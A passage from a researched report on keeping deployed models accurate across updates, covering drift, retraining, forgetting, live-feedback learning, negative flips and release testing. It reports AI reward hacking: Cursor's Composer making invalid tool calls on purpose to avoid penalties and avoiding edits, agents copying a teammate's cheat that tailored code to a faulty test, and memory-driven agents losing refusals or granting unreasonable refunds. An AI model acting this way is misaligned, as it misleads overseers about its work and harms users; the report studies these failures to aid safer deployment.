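Other studies show the same pattern. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for a second hospital in the Perth area, trained on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested on 455,496 visits from the next six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than its 0.860 in training, while its daily bed error averaged 7.42. *Risk prediction for 12-month post-prostatectomy urinary incontinence to support survivorship care* describes a locked model that ranked 465 later surgical patients well (AUROC 0.836) but predicted about 27 cases of incontinence when 38 occurred.

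When only calibration has slipped, an operator can keep the model and correct its probabilities. In the invented example, that means changing 10% to 15% and 40% to 50%. The correction requires recent cases with known outcomes, and it is still an update because users will see different numbers.

Models decay at very different rates. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports that a classifier of questions on the Stack Exchange forums fell from an AUROC of about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, which is worse than guessing. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found that a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 still reached 0.85 on patients from 2018, against 0.88 for the best training year. That figure measures only how well the model ranks patients, so the old model could still have had the calibration trouble seen in Perth.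 *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found no general decline in forecasts of computer load across 16 data series, but a few sudden jumps in error. Decay can also affect some groups of people more than others, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a statistical method for finding the groups most affected.

Developers would like to build models that stay accurate longer without new data. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) found that a language model trained once, in January 2012, had 30% higher perplexity on later news than one updated monthly (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word). They then tried to produce a future model from past ones, either by averaging the weights of earlier versions or by extending the trend in how the weights had changed. No method consistently beat using the latest version, so there is so far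 no reliable substitute for training on new data.

### Retraining on a schedule

Under periodic retraining, the operator collects recent cases with known outcomes, trains a new version, compares it with the current one, and releases it only if it passes a set of tests. GitHub describes this approach for the model that suggests edits in its Copilot assistant, and it replaced that model in several major releases after launch. Retraining on a schedule also suits regulation, because some regulators will approve a plan of future changes in advance.

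The children's hospital study is useful for choosing an interval, because Williams and colleagues ran nine retraining schedules over the same five years. A selection of their results:

| Retraining | Average AUROC | Average daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
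| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

A hospital that watched only the AUROC would conclude that retraining every three years was as good as retraining every week, even though the bed error more than doubled.

The difference between weekly and monthly retraining was not statistically significant. Retraining took about five minutes on four high-end graphics chips, so computing needs hardly affect the choice. The better argument for monthly retraining is that operators can gather more evidence on each version before replacing it. The hospital saw 187 children a day, so a weekly version would handle about 1,300 and a monthly version about 5,700. With monthly retraining, staff would also have a quarter as many versions to get used to. The study did not count negative flips, so its results don't show how disruptive each schedule would be.

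Retraining can fail because of the data used. At the second hospital, Williams and colleagues retrained their model every three or six months. The average bed error fell from 7.42 to 4.48 with the three-month schedule and 4.02 with the six-month one (the abstract swaps these two figures), but the difference between the schedules was not significant. Under both, the error still rose over the six years. Each retraining used all the earlier data, so a recent change, such as the COVID-19 wave of early 2022, made up only a small part of what the model learned from. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, reports that a locked model's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher but also declined.

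Training a neural network only on recent cases can erase what it learned from older data.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training on task A changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on A's examples. If developers then train the network on task B's examples, the calculation no longer measures the error on A, so training will change a weight that A depends on whenever the change helps with B.

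Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, demonstrated the effect with images of handwritten digits. They created several tasks from the same images by scrambling the pixels in a different fixed pattern for each task. When training switched from the first pattern to the second, errors on the first rose steeply and kept rising as training continued.

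A network that keeps learning needs plasticity, to take in the new task, and stability, to retain the old one. Holding every weight near its old value gives stability but leaves little room to learn. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to each weight in proportion to how much the old task depends on it. While training on B, the network minimises

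L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B. θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value after training on A, and λ sets how much A matters compared with B. Fᵢ is the weight's importance, a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix that estimates how sharply the error on A rises when the weight changes. The extra term pulls the weights back toward their values after training on A, and it pulls hardest on the weights that matter most to A.

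A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose both weights are 0 after training on A, which depends heavily on the first (F = 10) and hardly at all on the second (F = 0.1). Task B needs the weights to add up to 2, and its error is ½(2 − θ₁ − θ₂)². With λ = 1, training on B gives these results:

| Penalty | Final weights | Error added on A | Error left on B |
|---|---|---|---|
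| None | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equally strong on both weights (F = 10) | 0.17 and 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| Scaled to importance | 0.02 and 1.80 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The scaled penalty leads the network to learn task B mainly by changing weights that matter little to task A. Large networks usually have many solutions for B, so one near the old weights is likely to exist.

The method worked on the digit tasks and when Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on ten Atari games in turn. Each game was worth up to one point, which the network earned by playing at human level. Without the penalty, its total score stayed below one point, but with it the network learned to play several games. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting and found that it slightly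 slows the learning of new tasks.

The method has two weaknesses that matter in a live system. Fᵢ is an average over the old data, so a weight that matters only for a rare disease gets a small Fᵢ, and the penalty may not protect it. The method also assumes that the old knowledge is still correct, so after a concept shift the penalty pulls the model back towards a relation that no longer holds.

Replay is the main alternative. Developers keep a sample of old cases and mix them with the new ones, so that training accounts for errors on both. They can delete outdated cases, whose influence is harder to remove with a penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store has to grow with the number of tasks. Some operators can't keep enough data. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied machines at the engineering company Bosch that produce too much sensor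 data to store in full. Over five years the models had to cover 25 product configurations, many of which stayed in production as new ones were introduced. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included a separate model for each configuration.

### Forgetting in language models

Large language models go through several rounds of training before release and more afterwards, and each round can erode the results of earlier ones. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which training on new tasks weakened models' reasoning, reading comprehension, instruction following and refusal of harmful requests. In some cases the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the old kind of task, and developers can restore its performance fairly easily.

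How much a model forgets when it learns a new task depends heavily on the training method. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers that someone else supplies, which may be very unlike its own. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers itself, and training makes the ones that score well more likely, so it tends to find a solution close to what the model already does. Hou and colleagues report that a model forgets more the further its answer probabilities on the new task diverge from the old model's. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting even in robot-control models that learned one task after another with no special protection against it. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed either the reinforcement learning or the large pretrained model.

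A model that forgets little on average can still become less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had improved themselves by training on tasks they generated. The share of safe responses to harmful requests declined steadily during training, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. A test of only the skill being trained would have missed the decline.

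### Learning from live feedback

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has cut the time between updates to hours. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. The company releases a version, records which suggestions people accept or reject, uses those choices to adjust the model's weights, and releases the result. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours, according to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*.

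Reinforcement learning can teach a model when not to make a suggestion. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the version released that September made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

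In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In a comparison on live users, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

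A version that lasts two hours would be almost impossible to assess in a hospital. Cursor's Tab handles about 33 million requests in that time, so Cursor can measure very precisely how often programmers accept its suggestions. But acceptance is only a rough measure of quality. A programmer may accept code with a security flaw that nobody finds for months, and by then hundreds of newer versions will have been trained on the same kind of approval. Training on approval can also reward flattery, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

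A model in training learns to exploit any gap between the reward and what users want. Cursor's coding model, Composer, calls tools to do things such as read files, and Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, because this let it avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its rate of editing fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

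Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done will object, and each trick then becomes a kind of bug report. This argument applies to failures that users notice and the company measures. Cursor caught the drop in editing because it was monitoring Composer's behaviour, but a subtler fault could persist through many five-hour cycles.

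The broken tool calls were an example of a feedback loop, in which a system trains on data it has shaped. Such loops can arise without any cheating. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. A model gives them a 60% risk and alerts the nurses, who treat them early, and only 30 develop it. The hospital retrains the model on these records. The new version gives patients with the same symptoms a 30% risk, which is below the 40% threshold for an alert, so nobody treats them early and 60 of every 100 develop sepsis. When the hospital retrains the model on those newer records, the predicted risk rises above the threshold and the alerts return.

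Each version in this example fits its training data well, so it would pass the usual tests. The loop shows up only as swings in alerts and illness from one version to the next. To prevent it, the hospital has to record who received an alert and early treatment, and account for that in training. The two Perth studies could not have revealed such a loop, because both replayed old records and no one acted on the forecasts.

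### Models that adapt during use

Some models adjust to incoming cases without waiting for outcomes or users' reactions. Hou and colleagues distinguish this from spending longer on a hard question, because an adapting model carries the change over to later cases. It can respond to a shift at once because it doesn't need correct answers, but without them it can only estimate what kind of shift has occurred.

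Suppose a model compares each patient's blood marker with the average of the last 50 patients, so that it still works when the laboratory recalibrates its machine. Normally most patients are well, the average is about 10, and an ill patient's reading of 20 stands out. Then an outbreak brings in 50 ill patients in a row. The average rises to 20, and the model stops raising alerts because it adjusts to the change in patients as if the machine had been recalibrated. A locked copy running alongside it would keep raising alerts, and the growing disagreement between the two would warn the operator.

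A model can also reinforce its own mistakes. One technique that Hou and colleagues describe has a language model answer a question several times, treats the majority answer as correct, and trains the model towards it. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, this training pushes it towards giving that answer every time. As the share of wrong answers rose from 60% to 100%, the consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents would rise from 0.04 to a perfect 1.

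### Fixed weights, changing memory

Much of the recent work on continual learning doesn't change the model's weights. Hou and colleagues describe a shift towards storing what a system learns outside the model, as written memories, reusable pieces of code and revised instructions. This takes little compute, and people can read, edit and delete the stored material. Adding new entries doesn't overwrite earlier learning, as retraining can. But tests of the model on its own are of little use in predicting how it will behave once the memory fills up.

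Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and write down the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in its context and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another experiment, the researchers gave seven leading models of the time a short history of past cases, including the rating each action had received, followed by a new request. Many copied whatever had earned high ratings. One medical agent, whose history showed high ratings for reassurance, advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models behaved unsafely without the history. However, the researchers had written the 40 test cases to encourage this copying, so the failure rates don't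 predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

They also ran a simulated customer-service agent for 100 rounds and checked it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, and it had since come to associate refunds with good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions, but it shows why occasional checks may fail, since a single entry can change an agent's behaviour between checks.

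Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original rate. Refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 36.3% to 5.6%, when Shao and colleagues let software optimise another kind of stored material, the sequence of steps in a coding system. The new sequence looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous.

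### When agents learn from one another

Agents that work in teams can also pick up habits from a shared record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to satisfy the faulty test.

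Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in the shared record cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Small changes in wording also mattered. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated with no example to copy. Among team agents whose shared record was also empty but who were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

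An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that a recorded cheat spreads because the "accepted" label acts as permission and the code shows a method that works. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After one warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

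Agents were less likely to keep cheating when they could no longer see the example. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater, and cheating spread from 11% to 30% of agents over three rounds. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

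The choice of model mattered more than any of these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the experiments used programming problems with one faulty test. How often such habits start and spread in real workplaces is therefore still unknown.

A shared record changes with every entry, and no operator can retest the system each time. Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see other agents' graded work, and marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. It also makes sense to keep dated copies of the memory, like old versions of a model. Shao and colleagues could trace their agent's collapse to one refund because they had its logs. An operator who also had copies could have restored the memory from the round before.

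## Testing an update before it goes live

The simplest way for an operator to test an update is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and keep whichever gets more of them right. An update can pass this test and still make the system worse for its users, because a higher overall score doesn't show which answers have changed.

### Counting what an update breaks

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past cases with known outcomes. The current version of its prediction model gets 900 right, and a new version gets 920.

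| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 |

The update fixes 70 cases and breaks 50. The broken cases are called negative flips, and the negative flip rate is their share of all cases, here 50/1,000, or 5%. The compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, here 850/900, or 94.4%. Published flip rates are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of cases the old version got right, which would give 5.6% here (50/900).

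The gain of 20 cases may also be luck. McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two versions on the same cases, excludes the 880 cases where both were right or both were wrong. If the versions were equally accurate, each of the other 120 cases would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The test statistic is (70 − 50)²/(70 + 50) = 400/120, or about 3.3. This is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the hospital can't conclude that the new version is more accurate.

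An update that fixed 25 cases and broke 5 would have the same net gain, but its statistic would be 400/30, or 13.3, which is strong evidence of improvement. An update that fixed 100 and broke 100 would have a statistic of zero, even though 100 answers had gone from right to wrong. The hospital therefore needs to test the difference and also count the negative flips.

### A more accurate helper, a lower score

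Bansal and colleagues used their online game to test how negative flips affect people. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to sort objects on an imaginary assembly line into defective and not defective. An AI helper called Marvin suggested an answer for each object. Players who accepted the suggestion earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

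Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted would on average earn nothing (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, players had to learn where Marvin went wrong. Its errors followed a pattern in the objects' visible features, such as being both blue and square. The game lasted 150 rounds, and at round 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Each player got one of three versions of the update:

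- The error pattern stayed the same.
- The pattern became narrower, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so there were no new errors (the compatible update).
- The pattern moved, so Marvin made errors on objects it had previously got right (the incompatible update).

Compared with no update, the compatible update raised players' earnings and the incompatible one lowered them, even though Marvin had become more accurate. With the incompatible update, earnings dropped after round 75 and then levelled off as players learned the new pattern.

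An update can cost a player most of her earnings. A player who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 right answers in every 100 rounds and earns $3.20. Suppose the update moves the errors to 15 objects in every 100, all of a kind on which she has learned to trust the AI. If she plays as before, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents.

The study used crowd workers and an abstract task, and players learned after every decision whether they had been right. That feedback helped them recover faster than a doctor who waits weeks for outcomes would. But the researchers assigned the correct labels at random, so players could not learn to judge the objects without the model, whereas a doctor can recognise some wrong predictions without having learned the model's error pattern. The drop in the game is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss in a hospital.

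### Training against new errors

Bansal and colleagues also checked how compatible a model is with its earlier version after ordinary retraining. They trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000, compared the two, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Type of model | AUROC, first model | AUROC, second model | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
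| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The second model was better in all six comparisons, but in the worst one it got 60% of the cases that the first model had predicted correctly wrong. Few operators would deploy a model trained on 200 examples, so most real updates are probably less disruptive than these.

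Standard training takes no account of the old version. It minimises a loss L, which is high when the model gives the correct outcome a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty they call dissonance. Writing h₁ for the old model, h₂ for the new one, x for the inputs and y for the correct outcome, the new loss for each example is

L_c = L(x, y, h₂) + λ · 1(h₁(x) = y) · L(x, y, h₂)

The term 1(h₁(x) = y) equals 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula therefore multiplies the ordinary loss by 1 + λ in each case that the old model got right. If the new model gives the correct outcome a probability of 40%, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. With λ = 2, the loss stays at 0.92 if the old model was wrong but rises to 2.75 if the old model was right.

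A larger λ makes the new model more compatible but eventually less accurate. The trade-off curves in Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) are fairly flat in their first half, so developers can gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy. Developers can also cap the negative flip rate directly, as in earlier work described in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026).

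The penalty applies to new errors on every case the old model got right, including cases where nobody relied on it. For example, if a doctor trusts the model only on elderly patients, new errors on younger patients don't conflict with her understanding of when to trust it. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it preserves the correct answers one user trusts, and globally compatible if it preserves all of them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, which can improve the trade-off. But then different users may have different models, and the operator has to test each one.

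### Negative flips in language models

Language models show the same pattern. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers replace the general model underneath a specialised one. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to fit each of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 to the same tasks. On a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, switching from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed accuracy (72.74% to 72.91%), but 10.27% of answers went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right.

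Echterhoff and colleagues then trained the new adapter further. They trained it to match the new model wherever it predicted the next piece of text correctly, and to match the old model wherever it was wrong. This cut the negative flip rate by about 40%, to 6.1%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. It helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such update negative flips rose slightly. They also count changes from one wrong answer to another, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

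These methods need access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use them. It can only measure the negative flips and decide whether to switch. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that protecting a model's performance on old categories can make it worse at newly added ones.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three of OpenAI's models the same 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant.

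| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
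| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others. The researchers chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so the shares of questions that improved or worsened would probably be lower in easier everyday work.

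The last result also depends on the scoring. When the rules allowed small formatting differences, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for following instructions fell by only 0.04 points instead of 3.9. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, while a program that requires an exact format would fail more often. An operator should therefore choose scoring rules that match how people or software will use the answers.

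### When the same test gives different results

Xu and Wu asked each question 50 times because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 test cases right only half the time. If a tester runs the model twice and compares the runs as if they came from different versions, about 25 cases will appear to break and another 25 will appear to be fixed. Testers can first compare two runs of the old version to estimate how many results will change even without an update.

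When Xu and Wu compared one answer per question from each model, 175 questions across their nine comparisons seemed to go from right to wrong, but the full 50 runs confirmed a reliable decline in only 87 of them. The 50 runs showed 202 reliable declines in total, and 105 of those questions showed no change in the single answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found similar problems when comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. Comparing a single run of each model missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed over ten runs, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were false.

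Agents' results also vary between runs, because a small difference early in a task can lead to a different approach. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. With identical settings, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words did not remove the variation. An update that scores two or three points higher in a single run may therefore be no better than the old version.

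*Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test treats each outcome as fixed, so it can't estimate how much a repeated run would differ. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value doesn't make a comparison reliable if it is based on one run of each system. Testers need to repeat the runs and compare success rates on each task.

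*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a method for testing agents in which an update can pass, fail or be inconclusive. An inconclusive result means the test needs more runs. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. The standard formula gives a similar number if the tester already knows that the old version succeeds 90% of the time, but a tester who has to measure both versions needs about 215 runs of each.

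Running each of 50 scenarios 100 times takes 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 per run for a complex task, one test would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In experiments, Bhardwaj cut the number of runs by 78% by stopping each test as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

Another way to save money is to use fewer test cases. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) estimates an agent's full score from a subset of questions, but does not measure how well these estimates support release decisions. A subset can match the average score on the full test and still leave out the cases that an update breaks.

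### Regression tests for prompts and agents

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still works. For ordinary software, it can compare each output with a stored correct one, but a language model can word a correct answer in many ways. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points to methods that check properties that should hold in every run. For example, a customer-service agent should never refund more than the customer paid, however it words its reply.

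*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed test set of important cases and past failures. Operators would run it whenever they change the model, the prompt templates or the document ranking, or make a major change to the documents. They would check for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private data, then accept the update or undo it. *RAGFlip* (2026) counts negative flips, which are correct answers that become wrong, after a retrieval component changes. Such a change can break answers even if the model stays the same.

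Past failures make good tests, but they are hard to recreate when an agent's behaviour depends on a web page or database that has since changed. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) record the model's answers and the tools' replies so that testers can replay some steps and run others with new code. In a trial on six recorded failures with simulated model calls, the tests rejected the faulty code and accepted harmless changes every time. But if the new version requests a document that the old one never opened, the recording has no reply to replay.

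Operators can check whether their tests catch faults by introducing some deliberately. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) reports doing this with a system for handling support tickets. Removing key safety rules from the prompt reduced the share of answers that complied with policy by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on the other. A subtler change reduced it by 8 and 2 points. The automated checks blocked the altered system in all four cases. However, each set had only 60 tickets, so a two-point drop is about one ticket, and a check that sensitive may also block harmless updates by chance.

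Many testers use a language model to grade the answers, and updating the grader can change the scores. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had several models rate how relevant documents were to searches. When they replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini and kept the same instructions, 28% of the ratings went from right to wrong. Exact agreement with human raters fell from 56% to 36% on one collection and from 60% to 39% on another. An operator should therefore keep the grader fixed while comparing two versions, and check any new grader against human ratings before switching to it.

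### From the test set to every user

Operators run a fixed regression set first because it takes the fewest resources of any step in a release. The new version has to pass the cases that must not change and stay within a limit on negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The set misses problems nobody has recorded and kinds of input that became common after the operator collected it.

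Subgroup checks can reveal harm that an overall result hides. Suppose 200 of the hospital's 1,000 cases are patients over 65, and both age groups start at 90% accuracy. The older group has 40 of the 50 broken cases but only 10 of the 70 fixed ones, so its accuracy falls to 75%, while accuracy for younger patients rises to 96%. McNemar's statistic for the older group is (10 − 40)²/50, or 18, which is strong evidence of a decline.

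*CASPER* (2026) recommends testing groups of related cases, because a single case is too noisy and an overall average is too coarse. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 improved on economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics. However, an operator can miss harm in a group that nobody thought to define or that has too few cases. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the operator tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

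The operator also needs a rule for the overall comparison. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss the operator will accept, and the new version passes only if the evidence rules out a larger loss. In the 1,000-case example, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −0.1 to +4.1 points. The new version therefore passes with a margin of one point, even though the hospital can't show that it is better.

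Finding no significant decline is a much weaker standard. If an update fixes 5 of 100 cases and breaks 8, the decline isn't significant, but the confidence interval for the change runs from −10 to +4 points. An update can also meet a non-inferiority margin overall and still harm a subgroup. Small losses can add up over several updates, so the operator still needs to compare updates with a fixed older version, as the clinics require.

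Shadow running tests the new version on copies of live requests. The operator records its answers, but users see only the old version's. If each request has only two possible answers, staff need to check only the cases where the versions disagree, because these include every error the new version fixes and every error it introduces. In the example, there are 120 such cases.

Shadow running can't show how users will react to the new answers. The operator may also be unable to tell which version was right, because staff acted on the old version's advice, as in the sepsis feedback loop described earlier. A shadow agent can't be allowed to send emails or issue refunds, so the operator has to simulate the results of those actions.

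In a staged rollout, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users and expands it in steps. The other users keep the old version, so the operator can compare the two groups to separate the update's effects from those of outside changes. It is better to assign versions by user than by request, so that nobody deals with two versions at once. A staged rollout limits how many people a bad update can harm, but the early stages provide little evidence about rare failures, and early users may differ from later ones.

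The message-sorting system described earlier receives about 100 urgent messages a week across six clinics. If the operator starts with one clinic, the new version handles about 17 of them in the first week. A version that misses 5% of urgent messages on average, five times the permitted rate, would have a 42% chance of missing none that week.

A soak period is the minimum time an update must spend at each stage before the rollout continues. After four weeks at one clinic, the chance that the faulty version has missed no urgent messages falls to about 3%. An operator that releases a new version every week would have to slow down to allow a four-week soak. Even a long soak period misses harm that appears later, such as a fault that emerges only once an agent's memory is full. A prompt change at Anthropic passed the company's tests but still lowered quality in use, so operators need a way to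 undo an update even after careful testing.

A rollback rule specifies in advance which results will make the operator restore the old version, and who can order it. For the clinics, the threshold could be four missed urgent messages in a week, the same as for a retest. The rule prevents an argument about whether the results are bad enough, but it works only for problems the operator measures. Rollback also requires a copy of the old version that still runs, and it can't reverse a refund or a missed diagnosis.

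Going back to the old version is another update for anyone who has adapted to the new one. In the 1,000-case example, it would restore the 50 broken cases and break the 70 fixed ones. Yu and colleagues found that moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of ratings from right to wrong, while going back turned 21.8% from right to wrong.

Sometimes the operator can keep both versions. If the hospital used the old model for patients over 65 and the new one for everyone else, it would get 180 + 770 = 950 of the 1,000 cases right, more than either version alone. It should confirm this on fresh cases, because it chose the split after seeing these results.

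Choosing which cases to send to the old model is harder without such a clear dividing line. Sheng and Lu tested signals such as the new model's confidence and how far the two models' probabilities differed. The most useful signal depended on the task and the update. In three trials, they sent the 10% of cases with the highest estimated risk to the old model, and only one trial showed a clear net gain in accuracy.

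## Getting regulators' approval for changes planned in advance

Most operators can release an update as soon as it passes their own tests, but medical device manufacturers often need a regulator's permission as well. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change.

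This works for a hip implant, but an AI model may need regular retraining to stay accurate, and each new version would need its own application. The European Union has the same problem. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues write that cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers in the EU to sell models that don't change.

A US law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers include a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, in their application for a device. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

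### What a plan contains

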